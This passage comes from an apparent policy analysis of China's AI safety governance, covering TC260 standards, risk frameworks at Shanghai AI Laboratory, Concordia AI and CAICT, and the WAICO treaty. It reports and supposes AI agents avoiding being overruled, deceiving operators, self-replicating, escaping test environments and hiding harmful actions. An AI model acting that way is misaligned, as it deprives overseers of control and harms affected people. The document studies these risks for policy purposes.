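TC260 moved quickly from general guidance to standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it published a draft list of the standards needed to implement the framework. The standards on labelling AI-generated content were final by that autumn. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for classifying and grading risk. A draft on the risks of AI applications appeared in July 2026, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). A standard limited to applications might not cover the unreleased model in the example above.

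This record supports Sheehan and Singer's prediction that guidance becomes standards quickly in China, but the standards that got furthest cover content labels, which CAC knew well and already wanted to regulate. Checking labels is also much easier than checking whether a model resists being switched off. Grading took ten months to go from an invitation to a draft.

Work on agents has moved faster than work on loss of control in general. TC260 published a 90-page report on agent safety in the spring of 2026, which AI Safety in China covered. On May 8, CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint opinions on how agents should develop. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* considers them highly significant because regulators had previously treated agents as one more product built on language models. The three agencies call for developers to get better at discovering, interrupting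 and blocking an agent's improper behaviour and at recovering from it, and for users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. They also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities.

In the water company's case, the opinions would give the engineers a clear right to overrule the agent. They would also put some pressure on its developer to notice when the agent avoids being overruled. The opinions carry more weight than TC260's framework because three powerful agencies signed them, though such opinions guide policy and are not law.

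China's legislature also approved amendments in October 2025 that added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 1, 2026. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* calls this the first time AI governance has reached the level of national law.

The AI clause is more symbolic than practical. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that it creates no new legal requirements. The clause describes what the state will do about ethics, risk assessment, innovation and training data, but does not require companies to test models or report escapes. Its main use is probably to give ministries a legal basis if they later want to make risk assessments compulsory, since a national law now mentions them. The same amendments are much stricter on ordinary cybersecurity and place direct legal obligations on both buyers and sellers of key network equipment.

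CAC has also begun to warn about loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks. Concordia AI put these warnings at the top of a newsletter it published four days before version 3.0 came out. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported plans for a wider set of AI safety standards. If those standards include tests for the behaviour that TC260 now lists as an inherent risk, Chinese companies will have a practical reason to check their own models for it before release.

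## Risk thresholds and testing at Chinese safety institutes

Several Chinese institutions test AI models for deception, self-replication and other behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The main ones are Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing. There is little public evidence that any of them can require a company to hand over a model before release. They also disagree about how urgent the risk of losing control is.

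### CnAISDA's origins and role

CnAISDA, which China presents abroad as its AI safety institute, launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Some sources mistakenly date it to June 2025, when the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published the first detailed study of the association, Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). Zeng Yi had already shown a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" in a speech at the United Nations in September 2024. That phrase is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, whereas the English name puts safety before development.

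According to Concordia AI, the founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two think tanks, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. Both think tanks belong to MIIT. The China Center for Information Industry Development coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and has little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or speak for the development side.

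Before the launch, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become China's safety institute. With a network, the government did not have to choose one of them. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes CnAISDA as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body, and suggests that the government had not fully decided on its approach. Both explanations may be right. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, where Xue Lan, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who wrote a newspaper article about the launch, all work.

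The British and American institutes test companies' models, for example to see whether one could help a novice carry out a cyberattack. Singer and colleagues found few signs that CnAISDA would do this kind of testing. It has no regulatory power, and its main function is to represent China in discussions with its counterparts. DigiChina notes that those counterparts had started their international network without China. CnAISDA's leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible, but think the government's main motive was to take part in global discussions.

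CnAISDA's members hold different views on loss of control. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". CAICT considers loss of control unlikely in the near term. Foreign officials who meet someone from CnAISDA should therefore find out which institution that person works for.

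### Yellow and red lines at Shanghai AI Laboratory

Among the members, Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the most technical experience. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) call it perhaps China's most capable institution for evaluating frontier models in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The lab trains large models itself and runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests. This experience helps it notice problems that outsiders easily miss, such as a model that scores well because the test questions were in its training data.

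In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, along with test results that build on global best practices, according to AI Frontiers. The framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Its thresholds are red lines, which mark intolerable risks, and yellow lines, which serve as early warnings.

The lines create three zones. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone routinely if they keep monitoring it. If a model is in the yellow zone, they should strengthen its safeguards and deploy it only under controlled conditions. If it is in the red zone, they should suspend development, deployment or both. The companies' 2024 pledge sets no such consequence for a bad test result.

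To rate a model's risk, evaluators consider what it can do, who or what might cause the harm, and the setting it runs in. For example, a model that can copy itself to another computer is more dangerous if it also has the passwords to a cloud service. TC260's five risk levels also consider the setting, but they measure a system's general intelligence and have no separate factor for dangerous skills.

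The laboratory's companion evaluation covered recent open and closed models from Chinese and American developers. No model crossed a red line in any area.

| Risk area | Result, July 2025 | Covered in the February 2026 update? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes, with a new test in which resources are scarce |
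| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most models possibly yellow | No |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have become much more common since then. As a result, more models might now fall in the yellow zone for deception and self-replication.

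Most of the models crossed the framework's yellow line for persuasion, which meant they needed stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, but they were already in general use. A yellow line is a weak warning by itself if developers can cross it and carry on as before. The laboratory called these boundaries preliminary, however, and no company had to follow them.

The researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. They needed a more detailed study of how an attacker might use a model before they could say more. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) left this area out when they updated the evaluation in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, so the largest uncertainty of the first round remained. They also dropped a seventh area, collusion between AI systems.

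The update expanded the work on agents. The researchers monitored OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread quickly in China, as it interacted on Moltbook, a social network for agents. They also tested ways to reduce the risks they found. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* follows the "AI-45° Law", a principle that safety should keep pace with capability. A developer that followed it would move along the diagonal on a graph of safety against capability.

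The laboratory has a potential conflict of interest because it develops models that compete with those it might test. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it has statutory authority to examine models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. In an interview that ChinAI summarised, Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that China's rules do not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and depend mainly on timely reports to the government and "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers".

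A change in the law could let the state enforce a red line. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou wants strict criteria to prevent abuse of this power. Test results like the laboratory's could supply such criteria. Zhou also acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

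### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to track changes over time, which occasional evaluations do poorly. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

In each area, a model gets a capability score and a safety score from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The risk index combines the two scores and is higher for models that are more capable or less safe. If a new model is much better at hacking than its predecessor but refuses the same share of malicious requests, its index goes up.

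The first report found that the highest index reached by any model had risen over the previous year by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control (*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*). The highest index is a running maximum, so one badly protected model can raise it, and it never falls even if other models improve.

A running maximum makes sense for misuse because an attacker can choose the most helpful model. It is less informative than the results for individual developers about loss of control, where the danger depends more on which models people use widely and trust with access to other systems. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had a low index in all four areas. The index for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen rose and then fell in the three misuse areas. Loss-of-control risk increased sharply for Grok, from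 the American company xAI.

The platform also gives some evidence on the biological risks that the laboratory's update left out. Four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On one set of dangerous biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. These results suggest many developers had not added even basic safeguards, but a benchmark cannot show whether a novice could make a pathogen with a model's help.

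Loss of control is harder to measure. One of the benchmarks is MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with what it claims when pressured to lie. Only four of the models tested scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

The reasoning is plausible, but honesty is an indirect measure. A model that lies about sales figures in a role-play may still shut down when told to. A good score is also weak evidence, because the model may have recognised the test.

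In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that in the first quarter of the year, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One reason may be that misuse is easier to deal with. A developer can train a model to refuse known kinds of dangerous questions and add a filter to catch some of the rest. Keeping an agent honest is harder, since it will meet situations its developers did not foresee.

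Incentives may also matter. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as compliance with rules and rarely prioritize loss of control. Since regulators mostly check content, a company gains more from better refusals than from research on deception. Incentives can't be the whole explanation, though, because the platform also covers American developers.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, 2026, and reported on August 12 that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Increases in the first report were 17% to 50% over a whole year. Models had become much more capable by the summer of 2026, but some of the jump could come from changes in the platform, since new tests or a new formula can change an index even if the models stay the same. Concordia AI is not a regulator, so a company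 whose model crosses its threshold has no duty to respond.

### How CAICT ranks loss of control

In a report published on November 24, 2025, the think tank CAICT proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology, according to AI Safety in China.

CAICT gives top priority to severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems, though it gives no examples. It gives medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in some industries, which do relatively little harm but are likely and involve mature technology. It ranks loss of control of AGI medium to low because, although the harm would be extreme, it thinks this is unlikely soon and the technology is immature. The possibility of AGI becoming self-aware has the same ranking.

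CAICT's ranking makes more sense as a guide to what an institute can usefully do now than as a calculation of severity multiplied by likelihood. CAICT can test whether a chatbot leaks data, but it cannot test an AGI that does not exist. The calculation might produce a different order, because a disaster a million times worse than a data leak would deserve more attention even if it were a thousand times less likely. CAICT still took loss of control seriously enough to recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

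The weakness of this approach is that officials who wait until loss of control looks likely may not have enough time to prepare. Even MIIT's planned standards on agents will take years, and methods for controlling a much more capable system could take longer.

Whether CAICT's estimate of the likelihood is right depends on when AGI arrives. Zhang Yaqin, a professor at Tsinghua, said in a December 2025 lecture, which AI Safety in China summarised, that truly autonomous and adaptable AGI would take 15 to 20 years. If that forecast is correct, CAICT was right to call the near-term likelihood low. But in the same lecture, Zhang warned that deception by models was becoming more prominent and that the threat of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse had already risen from low to medium. CAICT's report did not discuss that kind of misuse, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had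 previously stressed its importance.

The 2026 measurements are relevant to how CAICT defined the risk, though they do not show when AGI will arrive. CAICT tied loss of control to AGI, while Concordia AI looks for warning signs in models that people already use. If an existing agent deceives its operators or gets around their controls, the danger exists now as well as in the future. Under CAICT's own scheme, a severe and likely risk in current systems ranks highest.

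In March 2025, before CAICT published its ranking, researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 models made decisions in situations such as a war or a pandemic. According to Concordia AI, many models chose harmful actions on their own and then tried to hide them. Models that were better at reasoning were often more dangerous. CAICT recognised part of the problem by listing "alignment resistance" among the frontier risks of models in its report, but its example of a medium-to-low priority is about AGI.

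The new figures are limited evidence against CAICT's ranking. They show safety stagnating rather than getting worse, and a low honesty score is very different from an AI escaping its operators. The real escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 are stronger evidence, though none was the AGI disaster CAICT had in mind. The ranking is still defensible for an AGI that permanently takes control, but it looks out of date for agents that evade human oversight.

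### What CAICT tests

CAICT's most detailed published testing covers misuse. In its July 2025 evaluations of 15 open-source coding models, it rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases, the code could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to get around their safeguards.

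Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partner institutions got a more reassuring result at about the same time, when they tested seven frontier models on PACEbench, a set of simulated attacks on networks with several computers and real defences. Some models exploited a single weakness, but none got past defences such as a web application firewall. The two results are compatible because an attacker who has attack code must still find a target, combine several weaknesses and avoid the defences. The researchers concluded that the models of the time did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. That conclusion no longer applies to the most capable models after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

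CAICT's work on loss of control has been less steady. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for a desire for power and hostility towards humanity. Ding noticed that the published updates then narrowed, and that the one for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. Version 2.0, released in February 2026, added deception, self-awareness and loss of control. It came less than three months after the report with the medium-to-low ranking, so CAICT evidently considered these risks worth measuring.

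CAICT does not test every model for every risk in its benchmark. Companies sign up voluntarily, and CAICT planned the first batch of 2026 tests for June and July, with certificates for participants. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the risks in version 2.0. They included tests of coding models and smartphone agents, and an assessment of how autonomously AI writes code. In early results, agents that run on a user's own device rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. In the spring of 2026, it was still unclear when CAICT would test systematically for deception and loss of control and publish the results.

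## China's proposals for international AI governance

Years before CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory began testing models for loss of control, Chinese diplomats told other governments that people must keep control of AI. China made this demand about weapons in December 2021 and about AI in general from November 2022. The table shows what the main texts ask for and which institution was supposed to handle each request.

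| Text | On human control | Institution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position paper on military AI, December 2021 | Weapon systems should stay under human control | UN talks on conventional weapons, where China submitted the paper |
| Position paper on ethical governance, November 2022 | Governments should require developers to keep AI "always under the control of humans" | No new body; an international agreement on AI ethics |
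| Statement to the UN Security Council, July 2023 | People need the ability "to press the stop button at critical moments" | International mechanisms for risk warning and response |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Developers should ensure that AI always remains under human control | An international institution, to be discussed within the UN |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023, which China signed | Risks may come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | No new body; international cooperation |
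| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Humanity should always control AI (Premier Li Qiang's speech at the launch) | The UN as the "main channel" |
| Xi Jinping's speech, July 2026 | Countries must "forestall loss of control" and keep AI "always under human control" | The UN, and a new organisation in Shanghai |

### From a stop button to loss of control

In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". In the passage MIRI quotes, he wanted countries to evaluate AI throughout its life cycle so that people could always stop it. This proposal is more demanding than the expert committee's 2021 Norms, which gave people a right to suspend an AI system but did not call for testing whether the system would stop.

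Three months later, the foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI and encouraged the use of AI to prevent AI risks. A laboratory might do this by using one model to monitor another for signs of deception, though this helps only if the monitoring model does not deceive the laboratory too.

Weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit, along with the United States and other governments. The signatories agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". Because many governments negotiated the text, it is weaker evidence of Chinese thinking than a text China wrote alone. Still, China accepted its reference to alignment almost three years before analysts were debating whether Xi had alignment in mind. China also signed it outside the UN, so although China prefers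 to work through the UN, it evidently does not require that to take part.

China separately continued to call for human control over weapons. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that AI should stay under human control at all times. According to Concordia AI, he warned of lethal autonomous weapons, an arms race between major powers and misuse by terrorists. A government white paper on arms control that November repeated the call for human control of weapon systems. It also described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses) as increasingly prominent. The white paper appears to be the first central government policy document to highlight that risk, according to AI Safety in China. Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention AI as a danger. China had recently co-hosted a workshop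 on AI and chemical safety, which may explain the attention to chemicals.

The strongest official statement on competition came from Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos in January 2025. He warned that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would end in a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for an obvious and serious danger that people ignore. He wanted countries to discuss "robust rules" under the UN. BAAI had warned of a "malicious AI race" in 2019, but this warning came from one of the country's most senior officials.

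The Action Plan of July 2025 has the most practical detail. In its opening lines, AI is an "international public good that benefits mankind", in the translation of Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its 13 proposals include several on safety, which Concordia AI lists:

- shared platforms for safety tests whose results countries would mutually recognise
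- a global framework for sharing information about threats
- risk assessments and emergency response
- more research money for interpretability, which is the study of how models work inside
- safety guidelines for open-source communities.

None of these is specifically about loss of control, but the first two would help with it. If a laboratory in one country found that a popular open-weight model hid its abilities during tests, users elsewhere could learn this before giving the model access to their systems. Concordia AI could not tell how China would implement the plan, because it came from the World AI Conference and named no government body to carry it out. But the foreign ministry published the text, so the plan has at least that ministry's support.

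### What Xi said in July 2026

Xi's keynote at the next World AI Conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), is the most senior statement on the subject. TC260 repeated part of it in its framework two months later. Xi made four main points, about open innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. The call for human control is part of his point about risk. Near the end, he says that AI is advancing at "a staggering speed" and that countries must "constantly refine measures" to prevent loss of control.

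Xi did not describe those measures or what losing control would look like. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS pointed to an essay published the day before the speech in the Party's main theory journal. The essay's idea of human control was broader than the usual one among Western safety researchers, and included preserving human judgment and power in a society full of AI. On that view, a country could lose control because officials stopped making their own decisions, even if no system resisted shutdown.

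In the paragraph where he discussed human control, Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. This is almost certainly a complaint about American export controls, which TC260 also treats as a safety matter. He called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date" and spoke of the "important role" of the UN, a weaker phrase than "main channel" in the Action Plan. The weaker wording may mean little in a short speech, but Xi was also promoting a new organisation, which could explain it.

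### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. WAICO is not a UN body, but *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

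Eight more countries signed on July 30 and 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the 37 signatories. Most are in Asia and Africa, and the group includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran. According to India's World, no Western or strongly Western-aligned country has signed or is expected to. India has not signed either, although it hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi earlier in the year.

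The agreement gives WAICO four purposes, set out by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. They are to make human-centred AI available to all, to create an open and non-discriminatory environment for its development, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and to address AI risks collectively while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. To pursue these aims, WAICO will:

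- match countries that need AI products and services with countries that can supply them
- help members build up their skills and institutions
- coordinate members' strategies, rules and technical standards
- support joint research and open-source development
- promote global governance in line with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organisations.

Safety is one of WAICO's purposes, but its functions do not include testing models, collecting incident reports or inspecting laboratories. Its work on technical standards could later include safety tests, and its decision-making Council can set up subsidiary bodies. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities in order as training, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, which excludes the weapons discussed in the 2021 position paper.

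Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a company in Hangzhou and disables a hospital's computers in Nairobi. Because China and Kenya have both signed the agreement, Kenya could raise the matter at the Council's annual session, and members might eventually agree on a standard for isolating test environments. But nobody at WAICO is responsible for warning other members or finding out what happened at the company, so Kenya would have to ask Beijing directly. If the hospital were in Texas, the United States could attend the Council only as an invited observer, because it has no seat.

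WAICO's members decide by consensus, and at least two-thirds of them must attend. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. With all 37 countries as full members and only the minimum of 25 attending, any 17 votes could carry a decision, with or without China's. But China hosts the organisation and has far more AI expertise than most other members, so its influence will not depend much on its vote.

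The agreement enters into force once three countries have ratified it, and as of late 2026 it is unclear whether three have. Countries sign before they ratify, but Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) already calls the signatories founding members. Magliveras thinks the low threshold should let WAICO start quickly, but if few other countries ratify, an organisation intended for the whole world would begin with a handful of states. WAICO had not settled its leadership when SESEC described it.

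WAICO can take money from members' dues, other governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they may not distort WAICO's purposes. The funding rules matter for safety because an AI developer could end up funding the organisation that coordinates standards for its products.

Around the same time, CAC also issued an initiative on the global governance of AI agents. Johanna Costigan pointed out in DigiChina's forum that it has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Domestically, TC260 covers agents in more detail than any other subject, but CAC evidently wants international cooperation on them without asking other governments to adopt China's rules.

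### Where experts go further

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of prominent scientists and policy experts, led mainly by computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada. The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025, days before Li proposed WAICO. Its participants signed a statement called the Shanghai Consensus, which warns that advanced AI systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". They wrote that some systems already show an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. TC260 did not list such behaviour as a fault in existing models until September 2026.

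The signatories asked frontier developers to provide assurance that their models are safe, and called for more research on AI that is safe by design. They also called for verifiable global red lines on AI behaviour. A behavioural red line forbids an act, such as a system copying itself to another computer without permission, whereas Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines deal with what a model is able to do. To check whether a developer has kept to a red line, other countries would need access to its models, test results or computers.

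No official Chinese text in the table sets a red line or offers inspections. The Action Plan's mutually recognised tests come closest, but a country could share test results without letting anyone check how it got them.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed the Shanghai statement. The Chinese signatories are more surprising, and include Andrew Yao; Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister; Xue Lan, who chairs the government's expert committee; Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun; and scientists from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Their signatures did not commit the government to anything, but people with such close ties to the state would probably not have signed if they expected strong official disapproval. Concordia AI, which reported on the meeting, is not a neutral observer because its chief executive also signed.

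Experts and officials differ even more on extinction. Zeng Yi warned the Security Council about human extinction in July 2023, the same month Zhang Jun called for a stop button there. Zeng argued that people had not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding some might take decades. He had already signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI and an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

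In November 2025, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, with around 40 contributors from China and abroad. They wrote that advanced AI endangers strategic stability, international security "and even human survival". They described scenarios including the misuse of AI for weapons and a loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. They noted that few countries take part in cross-border safety evaluations, and proposed a wider system centred on the UN.

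Governments would first agree on which uncontrollable risks threaten humanity and jointly restrict AI in sensitive work related to missiles and to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Shared tests would then give early warning. If the tests revealed a catastrophic risk, emergency protocols could suspend dangerous experiments and halt the deployment of models. This goes well beyond WAICO, whose agreement doesn't make anyone responsible for halting experiments or deployment.

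Deciding when to use the protocols would be the hard part. Suppose tests in Singapore suggest that a new Chinese model can evade shutdown, and the developer disputes the result. Under a UN system, either a technical body would need the power to overrule the developer's government, or governments would have to reach an agreement while the model stayed in use. If the decision went to the Security Council, China and the United States could each veto action against their own companies.

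CAC, China's main AI regulator, organises the World Internet Conference, so it had a good chance of seeing the report. The report got little political attention at the event. AI Safety in China found that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address AI safety.

Still, experts' language does reach official documents. In a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2025, Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist and academician who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that self-improving AI could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". TC260, a standards committee, expressed nearly the same worry in the preface to its September 2026 framework, though Zheng may not have been the source. Red lines and inspections have not made it into official documents, probably because they would restrict Chinese companies and let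 foreigners in.

### Shared rules or a bid for influence

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) argues that China mainly wants influence. China used to spread its standards by exporting equipment such as 5G networks, he writes, and now also wants to shape the rules. In 2024 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and development that passed by consensus. It also co-chairs, with Zambia, a group of about 80 countries and UN entities on building AI skills in poorer countries. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions with friendly governments and then take them to the UN. He thinks those positions will favour state control of information, and that Chinese models might censor topics such as the right to protest wherever the models are used.

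The best evidence for this reading is WAICO's design, which starts with training and with matching suppliers to customers. An organisation meant chiefly to prevent loss of control would start with testing or incident reports, and would need the United States, where several of the leading developers are. Xi made similar promises in Shanghai, including 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for people from developing countries, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that WAICO is also a way to get developing countries to adopt Chinese technology.

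Developing countries want much of what China is offering. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin and colleagues report that most non-government groups put safety first, while governments prioritized building their own capacity. WAICO's weak safety role may therefore reflect its members' wishes as much as China's.

Basu also wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China proposed, but by the end of July, 36 countries had signed the agreement alongside China. He expected countries to take Chinese help without adopting Chinese views, and that may still hold, because signing up for training and trade commits a government to very little. Schaefer says she will not be convinced that WAICO is gaining real traction until a broader range of countries joins.

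The evidence that China also wants shared rules for their own sake comes partly from texts written for Chinese readers. TC260 has made preventing loss of control a principle at home, where doing so does not help China win votes at the UN. In a 2025 interview, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, harshly criticised American technology policy. She also named two global dangers, losing control of advanced, self-learning AI and a miscalculation between great powers. She would not have needed to mention loss of control if her only aim had been to criticise the United States.

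China's interests have also changed. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group argued in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders saw the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while China's own models lagged. Those models are now close to the frontier, so a model that escapes human control could come from China. Lu also thinks China must engage with the risks that worry other countries to be a credible global leader, so its desire for influence could lead to better safety policy.

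Specialists who attended the 2026 conference still disagree about how much has changed. Paul Triolo called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking. His co-author Alvin Graylin found that regulators still used "safety" mostly to mean control of information, and he expected proposals about loss of control to gain little support. But several Chinese participants told Graylin, unprompted, that they favoured an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, perhaps linked to the UN. That is the most promising sign of interest in verification, because the agency is known for its inspections, though private remarks at a conference are much weaker evidence than an official offer.

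Graylin concludes that China intends WAICO to rival the UN, but that in practice it will complement it. This seems fair for WAICO, but China's intent is harder to judge in its wider proposals because nobody has made it choose between its principles and its interests. At the Security Council meeting where Ma spoke, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. As long as the United States refuses such control, China can support global governance without much risk of having to accept inspectors.

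China could show that it is serious about its governance proposals without waiting for the United States. Governments such as Brazil's or Indonesia's could ask for a Chinese model's results on tests for deception and resistance to shutdown before using it in a ministry. For that, CAICT would have to name more of the models in its safety results.

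## What public consultation changed

Chinese companies, experts and citizens can comment on many of China's domestic AI rules before they become final, while foreign governments have little say in them. Officials revise their drafts, sometimes heavily. Most of the known changes since 2023 made compliance easier for companies, and some strengthened protection for children, but none dealt directly with AI systems that escape human control.

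### How consultation works

Most of CAC's binding AI rules are departmental rules, which rank one level below the State Council's own regulations. The State Council's procedure for departmental rules, in its current form since May 2018, requires a ministry to publish its draft with an explanation and invite comments, unless the law requires secrecy. The comment period is "generally" at least 30 days. The Regulatory Review's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (2018) points out that the State Council gives no examples of exceptions to the 30 days. Foreign companies have long asked for 60 to 90 days so they have time to translate drafts.

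Officials also consult institutions they choose. After the public comment period, the ministry's legal office must send the draft, or the main questions it raises, to relevant agencies, organisations and experts. A second round of public comment is optional. The ministry can also invite experts to help write the text. A well-connected institute may therefore have three chances to influence a rule, while a member of the public may have only one.

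The drafters must give the legal office a summary of the opinions they received and an explanation of how they dealt with them, but they do not have to publish either. The Regulatory Review calls this "particularly disappointing", since the Party and the State Council had both endorsed giving the public feedback on its comments. Ministries must report rules on major economic and social matters to the Party committee at their own level, so some questions may be settled before the public sees a draft.

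*Notice the Comment?* (Balla, Wan and colleagues, 2022) examined the websites of 26 central ministries and 32 provincial and city governments in 2020. Only 16 of these 58 bodies published public comments, or summaries of them, along with replies. The Ministry of Transport and the central bank were the only central ministries among the 16. MOST and MIIT, which wrote the ethics review rules, were in the sample but not among the 16. CAC was not in the sample.

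Even these 16 bodies replied in only 49% of their 1,233 consultations. The ministries took about six weeks longer than local governments to reply, wrote less and were less likely to agree with the comments. Where the number of comments is known, more than half of the consultations drew seven or fewer, and only four drew more than 1,000. Balla and colleagues could read 653 individual comments, all sent to provincial or city governments. These averaged 94 characters, and only 8% mentioned professional expertise or personal experience.

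The State Council has a similar procedure for making its own regulations. NPC Observer notes in *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council’s Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025) that the procedure also applies, where relevant, when State Council agencies prepare draft laws, so it could one day govern work on a national AI law. A revised version took effect on July 1, 2026. Under it, drafters should hear from companies, industry associations and chambers of commerce, among others, according to Zhang Cong's (2026) interview with the justice ministry in People's Daily. The revision also speeds up work on urgent, narrow and uncontroversial regulations.

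These procedures do not cover principles, pledges or technical frameworks. The bodies that write them can decide for themselves whether to ask the public.

### Suggestions for the 2019 principles

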